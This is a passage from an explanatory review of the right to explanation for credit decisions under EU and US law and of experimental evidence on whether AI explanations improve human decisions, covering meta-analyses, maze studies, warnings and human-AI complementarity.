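Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, for decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. These include most systems that score people's creditworthiness. People can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even if a human made the final decision, so it can cover cases that the GDPR's right does not. However, a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, and applicants probably cannot rely on the new right before then.

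### Do the notices achieve their aims?

American lenders have sent these notices for about half a century, but their benefits are hard to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes the benefits Congress hoped for, but gives no figures on how many people correct their credit files, get a refusal reversed or discover discrimination because of a notice.

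Most participants in the FCA's experiment noticed a false entry, but the lender's message always showed it to them. Real notices may not mention such an entry, and real applicants have to find their own records.

CK's case shows that a demand for reasons can reveal a contradiction, but most people would not spend years in court over a €10 phone contract, as she did. A lender could measure the benefits directly by sending different notices to randomly chosen applicants, then counting corrected files and reversed decisions. Measuring whether notices deter discrimination would be harder, because it would mean counting cases that did not happen.

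### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Lenders object that people who know the reasons can game the model. Someone who learns that card balances matter could pay them off just before applying and run them up again afterwards. The risk is real, but an American notice reveals little because it need not include weights or thresholds. The explanation suggested by the CJEU, which tells people what would have changed the result, is easier to exploit, though many of the changes it might encourage, such as paying bills on time, make people better borrowers.

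Trade secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing a whole model than against giving one applicant a few reasons for a refusal. A competitor could not rebuild a scoring system from a letter that lists late payments and card use. Someone who collected thousands of detailed explanations might learn much more, which is a reason to let a court or regulator examine the most sensitive material privately.

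The amount of computation depends partly on the model. With six groups of factors, Sudjianto and Burakov needed 64 model calculations for each reference, or 3,200 for 50 references. A computer can do this quickly, but each additional group of factors doubles the number of calculations, so 20 groups would require more than a million per reference. Lenders can use approximations, but these introduce errors.

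Readable models avoid most of this work. In a GAM like the one for pneumonia, the program only has to read two points on each curve, one for the applicant and one for the reference, and subtract. Staff would still have to turn the results into clear reasons and check them. A lender that chooses a more complicated model for its accuracy should take into account the work of explaining it.

### Bias that no single notice can show

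Critics' more basic objection is that a notice explains one refusal, whereas bias may be visible only across many. Suppose a lender refuses 150 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, and the most common reason in both groups is a short credit history. Even if every notice were accurate, no woman could tell from hers that the lender refuses women twice as often as men.

An auditor with all 2,000 applications would see the difference immediately. The difference would not prove the model was unfair, because the women might have been riskier borrowers on average. To check, the auditor could compare men and women who received loans and had the same predicted risk. If the women defaulted less often, the model was overestimating their risk. The auditor could also retrain the model without the length of credit history. If the new model predicted defaults equally well but refused fewer women, the lender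 would have little reason to keep the old one.

Audits have limits too. Lenders do not always record applicants' sex or race, so auditors may have to estimate them. Auditors also cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid.

American lenders now have less legal incentive to look for such patterns. Regulation B used to refer to an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, but adds that courts may not agree with the agency's reading of the law. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*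 argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

The new rule kept adverse action notices and the ban on intentional discrimination. Federal rules therefore still require lenders to explain each refusal, but they no longer mention the kind of bias that individual explanations are worst at revealing.

Lenders still have reasons to audit their models. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) advises them to keep testing, because applicants may still try to sue over disparate impact under the Act itself. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* points out that many states also have their own laws against disparate impact. In the EU, data protection authorities can demand the information they need to investigate a company, which could include evidence about how its model treats different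 groups.

A lender that audits itself privately can fix a biased model before it harms more people. But the audit makes the lender accountable in Bovens's sense only if a regulator or court can see the results and act on them.

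## Average effects across experiments

Many of the experiments with clinicians, drivers and fraud analysts were too small to establish what effect explanations have, and their results conflict. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. It expresses each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

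*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to combine results across experiments and covered only nine articles. People did better with AI predictions and explanations than with no help, but no better than with the predictions alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) repeated the analysis with three times as many articles.

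### Most of the gain comes from the AI

Haag pooled 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options, and measured the share of answers they got right. He left out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations. This rule excludes the studies of fraud analysts and melanoma, so his result is partly an independent check on those studies.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
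|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who sees an AI's answer with an explanation does better than about 70% of people without help, but better than only about 54% of people who see the answer alone. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, adding explanations to the AI's answers raises the average score by a little over one point.

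Even that average may overstate the benefit of explanations. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or reporting that could distort the result. For example, some studies did not say how they had assigned people to groups, and others dropped participants after assigning them. Compared with AI alone, explanations had an effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

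Only four studies had a high risk of bias, so they may have differed from the others in some other way. In the comparison with no AI, by contrast, the low-risk studies found the larger effect (0.62 against 0.37).

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Lists of influential inputs and similar methods had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Haag suspects that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type, but he lacked the data to test this. He also found that 5 of the 68 comparisons with AI alone accounted for most of the disagreement among studies. Removing them left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10, so most experiments agree on a very small benefit.

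### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Haag measured accuracy, which can rise while people catch fewer errors, as in the earlier example with 100 cases. Whether it does depends partly on the AI's own accuracy, *p*. For a yes-or-no question, the effect of explanations is

change in accuracy = *p* × (change in share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (change in share of wrong answers rejected)

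Suppose explanations lead users to accept 5 more of every 100 right answers and to reject 10 fewer of every 100 wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, users' accuracy rises by 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. If it is right 60% of the time, their accuracy falls by 4 − 3 = 1 point. A meta-analysis of accuracy would count the first case as a benefit and the second as a harm, even though users behave the same way in both and have become worse at catching errors.

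*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that in the studies where people did better with explanations than with AI advice alone, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, who still did no better than the AI would have done by itself. The explanations may simply have persuaded people to agree with the AI more often.

### People and AI against the better of the two

A stricter test is whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Someone who scores 70% alone and 77% with an AI's help has benefited. But if the AI scores 80% alone, the pair does 3 percentage points worse than the AI would by itself.

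In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared human-AI combinations with the better of the human or the AI alone, using more than 100 experiments. On average, the combinations did worse, with an effect size of −0.23 (confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than this baseline when people outperformed the AI, but worse when the AI outperformed people. Showing people explanations made no significant difference.

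A successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to find new studies, extract their results and update the average. It estimates an average of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The two intervals overlap, so the difference is not good evidence that combinations have got worse.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think these averages are too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. The typical study in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 publications included groups that were told the right answer after each case.

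Berger and colleagues reanalysed the collection and found that the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two when people had explanations but no feedback on outcomes (−0.31, credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). It tended to do better when they had both (+0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Explanations and feedback might work together because someone who sees that the AI keeps making mistakes when it relies on a certain fact can be more careful the next time that fact appears in an explanation. With feedback alone, people learn that the AI was wrong but have less to help them predict when it will be wrong again.

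The evidence is too weak to support Berger and colleagues' claim that explanations help only with feedback. The positive estimate comes from 24 of the 370 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

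Feedback is also unavailable for some of the decisions that people most want explained, such as refused loans.

### Conflicting results on confidence

Studies of confidence disagree more than studies of accuracy, partly because they measure different things. Some ask people how sure they are of their own answers, some ask how much they believe the AI, and others observe whether people choose to use it.

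In Cohen and colleagues' visual-puzzle experiment, the first melanoma study and the insulin study, explanations made people more confident in their own answers but not significantly more accurate than AI advice alone did.

By contrast, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that explanations did not change people's confidence in their decisions, their trust in an AI system or how often they used its verdicts. They showed 208 people the system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants either used the verdict or said that it needed more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of how certain the AI was, and the rest only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty.

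One difference is that everyone in this experiment could click to read the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and nearly everyone did. People who can read the evidence may have less need to judge an answer by how well the AI explains it.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged answers from language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. For example, longer explanations might raise someone's confidence from 70% to 80% for right answers and from 60% to 70% for wrong ones, leaving the 10-point gap that would help them spot an error unchanged.

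Koch also cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge which decisions to leave to the AI. Those explanations made it easy to see how the model's reasoning differed from the person's own. A fluent justification does not show these differences, because it gives the reader nothing to compare.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether showing people how a model works makes them more willing to use it. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, and offered most of them a single choice between using a model's predictions and working alone. The model was a GAM, the kind of readable model used for pneumonia, and some participants saw its curves before choosing. Of those who saw the curves, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those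 who did not, but the difference was not significant.

Control mattered much more. When participants could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. A company that wants its staff to use a model might therefore do better to let them change its output than to show them how it works. However, these figures don't measure whether people change the right predictions.

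The experiment could have missed a small effect of transparency. Participants who saw the curves made slightly smaller errors on average (109 bicycles against 116). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed almost 1,300 people to detect a difference of that size reliably.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that results vary so much because an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, and most explanations do not. A list of influential inputs, for example, describes how the model reached its answer but doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

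Mazes are their clearest example. Suppose an AI predicts whether each of 100 mazes has a route to the exit. All of them do, but the AI gets 20 wrong. Solving a maze by hand takes a minute. If the AI outputs only "yes" or "no", the user can either accept every answer, including the 20 mistakes, or check every answer by solving the mazes, which takes 100 minutes and makes the AI useless.

Now suppose the AI draws a route for each maze, and its 20 bad routes all run through a wall. Tracing a route takes 5 seconds, so the user can check all 100 in about 8 minutes and spend another 20 minutes solving the mazes where the route fails. The user gets everything right in less than a third of the time. A heat map of the parts of the maze that most influenced the AI would not have this benefit, even if it perfectly described how the AI works.

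Small changes to the task can remove the advantage. A drawn route that reaches an exit proves that there is a way out, but if the route hits a wall, there may still be another way out. If the user has to decide which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit is not enough, because they would still have to find the routes to the other two.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They tested this in five maze studies with 731 people. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, presumably because the explanations saved them little work. In harder mazes, explanations made them accept fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to read reduced overreliance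 further, as did a larger bonus for correct answers.

These studies are stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated experiments, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how hard it was to check the AI's answers. They also show that overreliance is partly a choice. People who accept a wrong answer without checking may be making a reasonable decision about their time, especially if a mistake would do them little harm.

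As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Explanations did not clearly produce this result in any of the other 24. In three of those, people who saw explanations did better than either the person or the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

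The split is neat, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. One of their negative examples is an earlier experiment with written explanations of law-school admission questions. Cohen and colleagues reused that experiment's expert-written explanations, and people who read them got 55.5% of the answers right, less than the AI's 60%. With explanations from a newer language model, people got 72.5% right. So the same kind of question can allow useful checking with one explanation and not with another. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree, but their account can then fit almost any result unless researchers measure in advance how much effort checking takes, as the maze studies did.

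The account does make sense of several results from medicine and finance. Most loan applicants noticed a debt in the lender's message that was not in their profile, because comparing two records is quick. They had no similar way to check whether the lender's rule was sound. A loan officer cannot verify a prediction that someone will default, because the outcome is not yet known and depends partly on luck.

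It also fits the fact-checking experiment, in which participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with just over half of those who saw one. The explanations seem to have saved people some reading without making them clearly more likely to use a wrong verdict. Even with easy access to the evidence, people still used about 36% of the wrong verdicts.

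Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions. A developer looking for faults in a whole model does want to know how it works, as the pneumonia doctors did.

### Asking users to decide first, and warning them

If people accept bad advice because checking it takes effort, designers can try to make them think before they see it, for example by asking for their own answer first or imposing a short wait. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which these measures led people to follow fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its designs by customer satisfaction may reject the most effective ones.

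The price-estimation experiments also gave mixed results. Making a first estimate seemed to remove the harm caused by showing people the apartment-price formula. People judging car prices also answered first, but they still changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

Whether it helps people to decide before seeing the AI's answer probably depends on how well they know their own abilities. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This protects people from bad advice when their confidence is justified, but makes them more likely to reject good advice when it isn't.

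Warnings are easier to provide. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of invented tissue samples by which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong about all 10 with one particular mix of colours. Participants then classified more images without the AI. In the first experiment, the warning was that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, it was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

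The table gives the share of samples with that mix of colours that people got wrong.

| Experiment | AI on, warned | AI on, not warned | AI off, warned | AI off, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Second (198 people online) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Third (243 people online) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

In the first experiment, another group learned that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information in different words. They got 20% of these samples wrong while the AI was on, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant.

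The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that never received advice. This group got 4% of the same samples wrong in the first phase, so the AI's advice caused far more errors than the warning prevented. The warning had no significant effect while the AI was on.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped after the AI was switched off, because the warned group no longer did significantly worse than people who had never had advice, while the unwarned group did. This is weak evidence, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. More worryingly, people kept making the AI's mistake after it was switched off, in a task they could do almost perfectly by themselves.

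People also cannot learn from a general warning which answers to doubt. In the apartment experiments, a warning about the unusual number of bathrooms in a particular apartment gave people something specific to look at.

### When the AI is far better than its user

All these remedies depend on the user having a fair chance of improving on the AI's answer, which is not always the case. In the experiment with radiologists, for instance, the language model alone was more accurate than any of the groups it advised.

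Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 80 of 100 hard cases, and a physician working alone would be right in 40. The physician reviews the system's answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which is good by the standards of most experiments, but also rejects 10 of the 80 right ones. If the physician finds the correct diagnosis for 4 of the 10 rejected errors, accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, because 4 answers improve and 10 get worse. At that rate, the physician would have to reject 25 wrong answers for every 10 right ones to break even.

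An explanation that merely persuaded the physician to agree every time would therefore raise accuracy, but the physician would no longer be checking anything. Fok and Weld call it naive to think a person in this position provides meaningful oversight. If a hospital physician's only role is to approve the system's answers, patients may believe in a safeguard that does not exist.

An explanation that let the physician actually verify a diagnosis would still be valuable. If the physician could tell exactly which diagnoses were wrong and then got 40% of those cases right, accuracy would reach 88%. In practice, the physician might verify a suggested disease by ordering a further test to confirm it or rule it out. They could do this without being able to make the diagnosis, just as someone can trace a route through a maze without being able to find it themselves.

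Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which counts it as a mistake to accept any answer that turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even in the rare case where it is wrong. They would judge a person's reliance by whether the person chose the source more likely to be right, given what the person knew at the time.

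This standard is reasonable for individual decisions, but applying it requires knowing how accurate the AI is for the patients or customers in question. A system can perform badly when it moves to another hospital, as the chest X-ray networks did.

Another possibility is to divide the cases between the person and the AI. Cohen and colleagues calculated how this would have worked for their visual puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, the AI solved 60%, and people who saw the AI's estimated probability for each option solved 60.5%. If a computer had automatically accepted the AI's answer whenever one option was rated much more probable than the others, and had kept the person's answer for the rest, accuracy would have been 69.5%. But the share of the AI's errors that ended in a correct answer would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, because some of the automatically accepted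 answers were wrong and nobody would have checked them.
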